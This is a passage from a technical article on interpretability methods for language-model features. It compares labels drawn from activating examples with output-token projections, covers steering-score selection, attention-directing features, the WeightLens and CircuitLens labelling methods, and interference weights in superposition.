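| Activating examples and TokenChange | 65.8 / 48.9 | 58.8 / 47.2 | 51.1 / 40.3 |

Activating examples were clearly better for predicting what triggers a feature. On the output test, the methods differ by less than five points in these three groups, with margins of error of two to three points, and activating examples did best by a small margin for GPT-2's residual features. The table therefore only weakly supports Gur-Arieh and colleagues' claim that the output-side methods were better on this test, often by a wide margin.

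Adding output evidence to the examples also raised scores on the input test, by 9 to 14 points in the table, perhaps because a feature's promoted tokens are related to its triggers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suspect that a longer description gives the language model more chances to include at least one word that activates the feature.

The researchers then compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so neither description would be an adequate label alone.

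In the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation. One feature's examples suggested notable places and organisations, while its promoted tokens suggested self-reflection and purpose. Since both descriptions had passed their tests, a mismatch doesn't prove that either is wrong. But the tests are lenient, and the sample left out descriptions that failed, so we can't use the 13% to estimate how often a mismatch is harmless.

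Output descriptions can also help when there are no activating examples. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of features are "dead", meaning they never fired on the text used to label them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and used their promoted and suppressed tokens to write about 1,600 prompts for each. Of the residual features, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of the MLP features. Nearly three quarters of the features that fired did so on a prompt with only two tokens: a start-of-text marker and one promoted or suppressed token. This shows that the features can fire, but such prompts are too unusual to establish that they matter in ordinary text.

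Both output-side methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so they may fail for a feature that tracks a token's position in the text. Standard labelling tools miss features that are better explained by their output. The forum post *Automating Interpretability with Agents* points out that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, can't identify such features because it doesn't examine the tokens a feature promotes.

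### Recording a word and producing it

Steering means changing a feature's activation to push the model's writing towards some concept. Researchers usually choose which features to steer by looking at the examples that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this often selects the wrong features, and they propose two scores to find better ones. Both scores use the 20 highest-ranked tokens in the feature's output-token projection.

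The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also among these 20. To find the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as a possible next token and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. If amplifying the feature raises a token from almost zero to a probability of 0.8, for instance, the score is about 0.8.

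A high input score means that a feature's triggers match its output-token projection, but such a feature often doesn't make the model produce its trigger word. Feature 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on forms of "primary", and its projection lists them too. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to represent the current word as "primary", which later layers use to predict the next word. An analyst who relied on the projection would wrongly conclude that the feature makes the model say "primary".

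The projection of feature 8827 in layer 22 lists forms of "hair", but the feature's input score is 0, so those aren't the words on which it fires most. Its output score is 0.81, and amplifying it moderately led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues gave input and output scores to 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Only a few features scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. Even features with two high scores don't simply promote the text they respond to. One feature in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its projection, but amplifying it made the model write "lenses".

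The output score was useful for choosing features. Without filtering, the model's continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the steered feature's 20 tokens. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. Some of this gain is built in, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

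AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test because a judge model rates whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1, their result rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (21%). They claim a larger, two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered features with previously published AxBench scores, which were lower than those from their own unfiltered run. Prompting the model without steering scored above 1 on the same scale.

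Later work also suggests that activations alone are a poor guide to a feature's effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of steering with the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, these features were not the most effective choice.

### Readable tokens at different depths

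Liu and Deng compared what features respond to with what they promote, without running any text through the models. They calculated four projections for the features in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two are the input-token and output-token projections. The other two estimate how a feature's decoder vector affects attention in the next layer.

For the token projections, Liu and Deng asked whether the top tokens have a common meaning. A feature counts as "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens. They set the threshold for each of these three measures at the median for one layer and applied it to all the others. That layer was two thirds of the way through the model for the output side and an early one for the input side.

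In Llama, the share of features with a readable input side is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share with a readable output side starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. An analyst who checked an early feature only against the tokens it promotes would usually find nothing recognisable, even if her label for what triggers it was correct.

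In both Gemma models, the share of features with a readable output side is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. It averages 24% in the smaller model and 26% in the larger one. The share with a readable input side follows almost the same curve. One reason is that Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into token scores, while Llama has a separate matrix for each.

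The percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. About half the features in the Gemma models have a readable output side when all three thresholds are at the 25th percentile instead of the median, but only about 10% do at the 75th percentile. The pattern across layers is much more stable, especially on the output side, where its rank correlation with the original pattern never fell below 0.95 over this range. On the input side, the correlation fell as low as 0.72 for Gemma 2 2B.

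A language model's judgments of whether each feature's top five tokens had a coherent meaning mostly agreed with the classification (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the sample contained only features that had passed all three thresholds or failed all three, so it left out borderline cases. The spelling criterion may also exclude meaningful groups. For example, the "caught" feature in GPT-2 promotes words such as "asleep" and "red", which are not spelled alike.

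To test whether the output projections predict real effects, Liu and Deng ablated semantic features on the text that activated each one most and measured the change in the logit of the top token in the feature's projection. As a control, they ablated a non-semantic feature from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. In 16 comparisons across the layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama, the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

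This test favours the semantic feature because the token came from that feature's own projection. Removing the feature also changed probabilities across the whole vocabulary much more than removing the control did, which partly answers that objection. The researchers matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations. They used text that activated the semantic feature most strongly, while the control only had to fire on it, so part of the difference may come from how strongly each feature fired.

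### Features that direct attention

A feature without readable tokens on either side can still have a specific role. In an attention head, each position has a query vector and a key vector, and the head attends most to the positions whose keys best match the current query. When a feature fires, its decoder vector changes both. For features i and j and a given head in the next layer, Liu and Deng calculate

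s(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where qᵢ is what feature i's decoder vector adds to the query, kⱼ is what feature j's adds to the key, and d is the number of entries in these vectors. If i fires at the current position with activation aᵢ, and j fires at an earlier one with activation aⱼ, the pair adds aᵢ × aⱼ × s(i, j) to the head's score for attending to that earlier position. (This ignores the model's normalisation, which makes the calculation approximate.) Suppose the activations are 2 and 3 and s(i, j) is 0.5. The pair adds 3 to the score, which makes the earlier position's share of attention about 20 times larger relative to the others, because the head converts scores to shares exponentially. The usual attribution calculation leaves this influence out.

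The researchers then simulated how each feature would divide its attention among all the features in the SAE. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to only ten features. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most.

By these definitions, 40% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 54% in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama are query specialists. Key hubs are much rarer, at 3%, 6% and 1%. These figures also depend on the thresholds. If a query specialist only has to put 25% of its attention on ten features, the shares rise to 69%, 80% and 29%. The simulation is unrealistic too, because every feature competes with thousands of others, while only a few hundred might be active on a real input. Llama's SAE has twice as many features as the one for Gemma 2 9B, which may partly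 explain its lower figures.

The ablations are better evidence that such features exist. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention more than removing a matched control in 93% to 100% of pairs, typically by a factor of around 100. Removing a key hub had a larger effect than removing its control in 88% to 98% of pairs, typically by a factor of between 9 and 37. The absolute effect of a key hub was small, usually around a tenth of a percentage point of attention, averaged over all later positions. These controls also weren't matched for activation.

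No list of tokens can describe this kind of role. An accurate label might be "makes this position attend to an earlier name", but an analyst could find this only by examining what the head attends to. Liu and Deng identified features with readable tokens separately from those with a role in attention, so some features belong to both groups. In Gemma and the later layers of Llama, semantic features tended to have weaker links to attention than other features. In Llama's early layers, semantic features with readable input tokens could have stronger links, perhaps because later computation depends on locating the words they respond to.

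### Separating a wrong label from an incomplete one

A mismatch may mean that the label is wrong, or only that it leaves out the feature's function. To tell which, an analyst has to change the text and measure whether the feature fires.

For L21F91, she could write sentences in which "the basis of" is unlikely to follow "on", such as "She left the cup on", and sentences without "on" that lead naturally to "based on". If the feature fires on "on" whether or not a phrase like "the basis of" is likely to follow, then "on" correctly describes one of its triggers, and the promoted phrases add information about its function. If it fires only when such a phrase could plausibly follow, "on" is too broad and she should correct the label. The existing examples already show that "on" is incomplete, because the feature also fires on verbs.

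She can test the function separately by ablating the feature on ordinary text where it fires. If "the basis of" helps describe its function, ablation should make these words less likely, perhaps over several tokens. She should compare the result with ablating other features that have the same activation and decoder length at that position, and so write equally strongly. Amplifying the feature can also be informative, but activations far above its normal range may produce effects that never occur in practice.

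A label can accurately describe what activates a feature but not what the feature promotes, or the reverse. "Primary" is a good label for what triggers feature 9508, but a poor description of what the feature makes the model say. "Sum ends in 5", the rejected label for an addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described the feature's usual consequence but not its trigger. Other features, such as the greater-than features in GPT-2 small, need one label for the trigger and another for the effect.

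Agreement between the two projections can also mislead. If a feature's encoder and decoder vectors were identical, and the model used the same matrix for input and output tokens, the two projections would list essentially the same tokens, whatever the feature did. Gemma comes fairly close to this. In its 9B model, the average cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors is about 0.8, though it drops to about 0.55 in early layers. So when "primary" appears in both projections of a Gemma feature, this is partly because of how the model and the SAE represent words, and it adds little evidence for the label. In Llama, the encoder and decoder vectors are much less similar and the token matrices are separate, so the same agreement would be stronger evidence.

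## Naming features automatically from weights and circuits

Tracing connections by hand takes too long for a model with hundreds of thousands of features. In *Circuit Insights* (ICLR 2026), Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated the work for transcoder features with two methods. WeightLens names a feature from the weights, without example texts or a language model to write the label. CircuitLens starts from example texts but keeps only the words that made the feature activate. They compared both methods with ordinary labeling from example texts in ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. The WeightLens comparison covered about 250 features per layer, far more than the nine blind case studies on GPT-2.

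### Inheriting tokens from upstream features

WeightLens goes through the layers in order. For each feature, it first calculates the input-token and output-token projections and keeps only the outliers. A token counts as an outlier if it scores 4 standard deviations above the vocabulary average in GPT-2 small, or 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Input outliers are candidates for what triggers the feature, and output outliers indicate what it promotes.

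WeightLens then calculates the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers and picks out the features whose weights are more than 3 standard deviations above the average. It has already labelled these upstream features, so it adds the tokens in their labels to the candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. It merges different forms of a word, such as "plots" and "plotted". It can also add the promoted tokens to the label, but it cannot check them.

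Feature L20F8684 in Gemma shows why inheritance is useful. It fires on forms of the word "all", but the top tokens in its input-token projection are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. One of its strongest upstream connections is from L18F8684, a separate feature with the same number, whose projection lists "All", "all" and "ALL". L20F8684 can therefore inherit "all" as a candidate. The researchers traced the prompt "The team completed all" to see whether the model used this connection. L18F8684 contributed 8.03 to L20F8684, second only to the 8.91 that came directly from the embedding of "all".

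The final step is essential because the cut-off for upstream features admits many irrelevant ones. Each Gemma transcoder has about 16,000 features. If their virtual weights to a given feature followed a normal distribution, about 22 features in every earlier layer would pass the cut-off by chance, or more than 400 in total for a feature in layer 20. Real weights won't follow that distribution exactly, but most of the candidates may still have passed by chance.

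### Where the assumptions fail

WeightLens assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. Many of the outliers were meaningless, as with "Penh" and "Gaulle". For example, L21F199 fires mainly on insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest upstream connections comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Running the model on the inherited tokens filtered out the unrelated ones. A feature that adds up many weak inputs, as GPT-2's economic-statistics feature probably does, would be a more serious problem, because there might be no input that stands out enough to become a candidate.

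WeightLens also assumes that a token that characterises a feature will activate it in any context, or with none. This assumption failed for L3F9607, which Neuronpedia labels "snippets of python code using matplotlib", a library for drawing charts. A layer 2 feature that fires on "plots" and "plotted" has a strong connection to L3F9607, which fits the Neuronpedia label. But neither word activates L3F9607 by itself, so WeightLens discarded both, and its label leaves out charts. It kept "receptor", which activates the feature by itself and often appears in the feature's top examples, though the Neuronpedia label omits it.

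Many features had no token that passed validation. WeightLens produced a validated label for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-2's lower cut-off for tokens may explain some of the difference between models.

In Gemma and Llama, coverage was lowest in the middle layers. Layer 12 of Gemma was the hardest to label from weights, and most of its features respond to very specific patterns in context. WeightLens is poorly suited to such features because it follows only connections within one token position and ignores what attention heads bring from other positions. This can't fully explain the drop in coverage, since GPT-2 also has attention heads but showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that the drop comes from how Gemma and Llama encode position, which adds nonlinear steps, but they didn't test this.

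### Scores against labels from examples

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the labels on four metrics using FADE, a framework that uses a language model as judge. To measure clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the score is high if these activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. To measure responsiveness and purity, a language model rates how closely ordinary texts match the label. Responsiveness is high if the feature activates more strongly on matching texts than on random ones, and purity is high if it activates on little else. To measure faithfulness, the researchers change the feature's activation, and a language model judges whether the labelled concept becomes more or less common in the output.

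The table averages the scores over the ten layers. For both baselines, a language model wrote the labels from examples that activate the feature. Neuronpedia uses the examples with the strongest activations, while MaxAct* uses 15 texts drawn from the feature's 1,000 strongest activations.

| Label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
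| WeightLens with promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens produced clearer labels than both baselines in every layer. Some of this advantage may come from the form of its labels. A language model asked to write texts for the label "all" will almost certainly include the word, but one given "words related to describing a process" could more easily miss what activates the feature. WeightLens's advantage in responsiveness is small and appears only from layer 12 onwards. MaxAct* scored higher in the four earlier layers tested.

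WeightLens had lower purity than either baseline in all ten layers, and in layer 10 it scored 0.29, against 0.55 for MaxAct*. The researchers take this as a sign that many features depend on context that WeightLens misses. A label can be correct about one trigger and still have low purity because the feature also fires on text the label doesn't cover, as might happen with "receptor" for L3F9607.

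Adding promoted tokens reduced clarity and hardly changed the other scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that output evidence improved labels, but they gave it to a language model along with activating examples. When a language model summarised the two WeightLens token lists, clarity recovered slightly, to 0.59, perhaps because the model could leave out irrelevant tokens.

Faithfulness was close to zero for every method, so the scores can't be used to tell which labels best describe a feature's effect. The highest scores, around 0.15, came from the last layer, where a feature acts most directly on the output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to the transcoders. An SAE on the residual stream decomposes the whole stream, but a transcoder feature is only one small addition to it, and other parts of the model may have the same effect. Changing one feature therefore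 rarely changes the output much. They suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits instead.

These scores probably overstate how well all the methods work, since WeightLens can be scored only on features for which it found a label. Labels from examples also did poorly on the features WeightLens could not label. Connections and examples therefore tend to fail on the same features, which limits how much one can make up for the other.

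### Reducing a text to what drove the feature

CircuitLens is meant for features that depend on context. It samples 100 texts from the full range of a feature's activations, giving extra weight to the rare strong ones. It then calculates how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head, keeps the outliers and masks the rest of the text, so the labelling model receives only the token on which the feature fired and the tokens that helped to activate it. CircuitLens can also include later words that the feature helped to produce, as it did for L21F91.

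*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect masking to help. It measured which tokens contributed to the activations of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a labeller who focuses on the words around the activating token may miss much of what caused the activation.

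The Gemma feature L12F619 is the clearest example of what CircuitLens adds. The texts that activate it have no obvious topic or word in common, but the tokens that contributed to its activation showed that each activating word referred to something already mentioned or marked as known. Some of the contributing tokens were earlier mentions of the same thing, and others were words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter".

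The pattern is hard to find without masking. Suppose a feature fires on "bridge" in an engineering report, "enzyme" in a chemistry paper and "treaty" in a history book. The three words alone don't suggest a label. After masking, the texts read "a bridge … this bridge", "an enzyme … the enzyme" and "a treaty … the treaty", which makes it easy to see that each word repeats an earlier mention.

The label for L12F619 is plausible, but the researchers didn't report a direct test of it. One such test would be to put "a bridge" in a text that hasn't mentioned one and check whether the feature stays off. Like other attributions, this one doesn't show how the heads found the contributing tokens.

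### Grouping examples by their circuit

A feature may have several triggers, so CircuitLens also groups the example texts before labelling the feature. For each text, it lists the upstream features and attention heads that contributed strongly, and drops any that appear in only a few texts. It measures the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number of distinct contributors across both lists. If one text has contributors A, B, C and D and another has B, C, D and E, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. A clustering algorithm groups similar texts, and a language model describes each group, then merges the descriptions into one label.

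For L21F612, this separated texts about anatomy from texts with dashes. In the anatomy group, the feature often fired on words such as "and", "our" and "the", which don't indicate the topic by themselves. But it consistently helped the model produce names of body parts, such as "knee" after "flexion in".

The groups depend on a similarity setting that the researchers have to choose. One setting split a feature for colours into white clothes and green or black containers, and left a grey mouse and some white flowers as outliers. A slightly looser setting put all of them in one group, which the researchers thought gave a clearer interpretation. They also found three features, none of which they could interpret, that contributed to most texts for both L21F612 and the colour feature. Contributors like these can make unrelated texts look similar.

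The next table gives the average scores for CircuitLens, including its output evidence. The baselines differ from those in the first table in six of the ten layers, probably because the researchers used different samples of features. Scores therefore can't be compared between the tables.

| Label | Text searched | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
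| CircuitLens and WeightLens | 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | not fully documented | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The comparison on 2.3 billion tokens is the fairest, because CircuitLens and MaxAct* both used a feature's strongest activations in the same text. CircuitLens scored much higher on clarity and slightly higher on responsiveness and purity. This suggests that masking and grouping help, although the two methods also gave the labelling model different instructions. With only 24 million tokens, CircuitLens scored considerably lower than MaxAct* on responsiveness and purity. The researchers call these results competitive, which is true of clarity but generous for the other two metrics. The smaller run also sampled the whole range of activations instead of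 the strongest ones, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

CircuitLens also needs a lot of computing time. Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features takes about eight hours on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. At that rate, all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take about 3,400 hours, and examining 15 generated tokens for each text would add roughly 5,100 hours.

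### What a feature could read and what it did read

WeightLens and CircuitLens can give the same feature different labels without either being wrong, because they describe different things. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) makes this distinction explicit. Its static mechanism describes what a transcoder feature can read and write through its weights, while its dynamic mechanism describes which of these connections were active on a chosen text.

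They applied this to a biology textbook, using a transcoder to link SAE features in layer 20 of a Gemma model to SAE features in layer 21. The static strength of a link is the weight from the earlier SAE feature to the transcoder feature, multiplied by the weight from the transcoder feature to the later SAE feature. The dynamic score is the static strength multiplied by the transcoder feature's activation, and it is zero unless both SAE features are active on the same token.

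Suppose a transcoder feature has a weight of 0.5 from "lungs", 0.8 from "gills" and 0.4 to "oxygen transport". The static strengths are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for lungs and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for gills, so an analyst looking only at the weights might label the feature "gills". In a sentence about human breathing, where "gills" is inactive and the transcoder feature fires at 3, the dynamic scores are 0.5 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.6 for lungs and 0 for gills. That sentence alone would support "lungs", but the feature may still respond to gills in other text. A label that covers both, such as "breathing organs", would be better than either.

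The dynamic score is weaker evidence than an attribution because it records only whether the earlier SAE feature was active, not how strongly it fired or how much it did to activate the transcoder feature. It also leaves out negative weights, so it can't show what suppressed a feature. Winnicki and colleagues describe their weights as linear approximations and plan to add links based on attribution.

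WeightLens combines static evidence with just one dynamic test, a run on a single token, so it couldn't determine what the "plots" feature does for L3F9607. The connection exists in the weights, but finding out whether the model uses it requires text in which L3F9607 fires, such as matplotlib code.

### When labels agree because one was copied

If features are labelled from their neighbours' labels, the labels will agree even if they are all wrong. *Circuit Insights* warns that without validation, noise would compound from layer to layer and quickly ruin the labels. The paper doesn't report how fast this happens. As an illustration, if one label in ten went wrong at each layer and every later label on the path inherited the mistake, only about 35% would be right after ten layers. A check that caught nine out of ten new mistakes would raise this to about 90%.

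WeightLens gets independent evidence by running the model. Whether "all" activates L20F8684 doesn't depend on the label given to the upstream feature, L18F8684. If that label wrongly included "Penh", the token would become a candidate for L20F8684's label too, but it would be dropped when the run showed that it didn't activate L20F8684.

The run can't restore a token that is missing from the list, so omissions can still spread. Suppose a layer 5 feature responds to charts and gets most of its input from L3F9607. It inherits "receptor" but not "plots", which WeightLens discarded two layers earlier. If "receptor" also activates the layer 5 feature, it becomes that feature's validated label, and the two labels agree although both leave out charts. The later feature could recover "plots" from its own projection or another upstream feature if one of those connections is strong enough. A token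 can also pass because the feature fires on the word by itself, even though the feature may not fire on it in ordinary text.

CircuitLens mostly avoids the problem because it groups texts by which features contributed, regardless of those features' labels, and gives the labelling model only words from the texts. The version that combines it with WeightLens is less safe because it instructs the labelling model to include the WeightLens tokens even if they don't fit the other descriptions, so the model isn't allowed to reject an inherited mistake.

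Arora and colleagues describe groups of neurons without using inherited labels. Their system bases each description on the prompt tokens that drove the group and the next tokens it affected. A second language model predicts these effects from the description. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. This is evidence from the model's behaviour, but switching off most of the other groups had little effect on the answer.

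Labels can also score well on a test because it reuses the descriptions that produced them. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the features of an attribution graph into groups. It saw the features' written descriptions, the original prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens, but not how the features were connected. Another step summarised each group from its members' descriptions. A language model then had to pick, from ten descriptions, the one that belonged to a group. It succeeded for 80.8% of the automatic groups and 66.6% of the human ones. When it had to recognise texts that activated the features, the scores were 81.7% and 81.8%. These figures are for groups of roughly similar size. The automatic groups had a large advantage only in the test that reused the kind of evidence used to form them.

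Patel and colleagues also ran an independent test on questions about capital cities. Their method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. A method that ignores connections is unlikely to distinguish a feature for 6 + 9 from one for sums ending in 5 if their descriptions are similar.

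Existing labels can influence what people look for, too. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed features alongside descriptions on which several automatic explanations agreed. One expert couldn't find a pattern in a feature's examples, so they took "careful examination of records" from these descriptions as a candidate. Another read the description "missing" before looking at the examples, then searched the examples for it. Both found that their candidate fitted the examples poorly and marked the label for revision.

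No published study appears to have measured how often a wrong label spreads from one layer to the next. The benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) would be a good starting point. Its 84 partly artificial circuits have annotations for 163 components, so researchers can compare an explanation with a known answer. They could give one component a wrong label, use a method to name the downstream components, and count how many of the new labels repeat the mistake.

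## Large connections that do no useful work

The strongest token connections of Gemma's feature for "all" were to tokens such as "Penh", which don't activate it. An analyst who trusted the connections over the feature's activating examples would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. Connections like these are probably interference weights, a side effect of fitting many features into few dimensions.

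### Why unrelated features have large weights

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and each of its transcoders has more than 20,000 features. At most 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another, so most pairs of features have a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not they are related. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculates that two random directions in d dimensions have an expected squared cosine similarity of exactly 1/d. With 768 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.036.

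An analyst looks at a feature's strongest connections, which can be large by chance. Among 20,000 random decoder vectors, the best match for a given encoder vector would have a cosine of about 0.15, four times the typical value. The analyst could therefore list a feature's ten strongest neighbours even if it had no real connections.

Features in a trained model don't point in random directions, but training can't remove the useless connections between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies small networks that compress features into fewer dimensions and must then recover each one. With five features and two dimensions, training can arrange the features as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two nearest neighbours and −0.81 to each of the remaining two. Ideally,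 each feature would connect only to itself, and its weights to the other four would be zero.

With a bias of −0.31, the arrangement works well if only one feature is active. At an activation of 1, that feature's output is 0.69, and the others get totals of zero or less, which the network sets to zero. The weight of −0.81 makes no difference here, although it is nearly as large as the useful weight. It does harm when two features 144° apart are both active at 1, because each then gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 and the network outputs zero for both. If such features are rarely active together, the total error is still smaller than if the network left out three of the five features.

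In the pentagon, the useful weights are the largest, but this doesn't hold in general. Olah and colleagues also trained a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where features had useful connections to each other as well as to themselves. The useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Another test could be to train the model twice from different random starts. In their simplest toy model, the useful weights were positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were independent of those in the other. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary, and an analyst can rarely retrain a large language model to check a label.

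Comparing a connection with chance doesn't show whether it does useful work either. In the models Wang mapped, between 70% and 89% of pairs of attention heads were aligned much more or much less than random directions would be. Wang cautions that such a map shows which channels the weights permit, not which ones the model uses on text. Still, the strongest links between heads led to the known induction heads, which help a model copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating the group of heads that contained them eliminated 94.7% of this copying.

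### Counting only features that fire together

Ameisen and colleagues ran into interference when they tried to interpret virtual weights in their 18-layer model. Many of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. For a sample of 1,000 features, they checked which connections joined features that fired together at least once in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since those tokens may not have included the text on which a connection matters.

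Their remedy was to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features fire together. Write Vᵢⱼ for the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, aᵢ and aⱼ for their activations, and E for an average over all tokens. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢ, counted as zero wherever j is inactive]

This is i's average direct contribution to j at the same token position. Dunefsky and colleagues had calculated a similar average for GPT-2. Because weak activations often have mixed meanings, Ameisen and colleagues also defined a version that gives more weight to tokens where j fires strongly. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

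TWERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

In an invented example, the game feature has an activation of 2 on ten tokens and 0 on all others. The "average activation" in the table is the upstream feature's average over those ten tokens.

| Upstream feature | Virtual weight | Behaviour on the ten tokens | Average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | 0.5 | Fires at 3 on eight of them | 2.4 | 1.2 |
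| Tax law | 1.0 | Never fires | 0 | 0 |
| Common punctuation | 0.02 | Fires at 30 on all of them | 30 | 0.6 |

Ranking the connections by raw weight puts tax law first, while TWERA removes it. For the real game feature, reordering by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for Ultimate frisbee.

The punctuation row shows a drawback of TWERA, which ranks this connection second despite its tiny virtual weight because the feature is so active. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with extremely small virtual weights and high TWERA values, so the method both removes large interference weights and changes which of the remaining connections seem important. *Circuit Insights* criticises TWERA for being sensitive to the dataset used to calculate it.

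This dependence is a particular problem for checking labels. Virtual weights are useful partly because they don't come from the text that supplied the activating examples, and reweighting them with that text removes some of this independence. For example, the feature labelled "chess moves" fires on any letter followed by a digit. In text with many chess games and few seat numbers, its connections to chess features would get high scores and its connections to seating plans almost none, so the reweighted connections would support the wrong label, just as the examples from that text did.

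ERA and TWERA also measure inhibition poorly. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so the connection scores zero on both measures. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names suppress "can't answer" features through connections that are essential to the model's behaviour, but the ERA scores of these connections get closer to zero as the suppression becomes more effective.

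*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that interference among SAE features depends on which features a model uses together as well as on how much their directions overlap. But the fact that two features fire together doesn't show whether the connection between them improves the model's predictions.

### Expanding a one-layer model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits. The table shows the six kinds of weight, with counts worked out from the model's dimensions.

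| What the weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to a logit | 21.0 million |
| Feature to a logit | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to a logit, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Current token or position to a feature | 21.0 million |
| Attended token or position to a feature, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Two tokens or positions, affecting where a head attends | 104.9 million |

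The expanded version of the model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original. Because the model has no normalisation, the expanded version gives exactly the same outputs as the original after a correction for the transcoder's errors. But it is only a description of the model. Researchers can delete a single virtual weight in the expanded version, but no edit to the original parameters would have the same effect.

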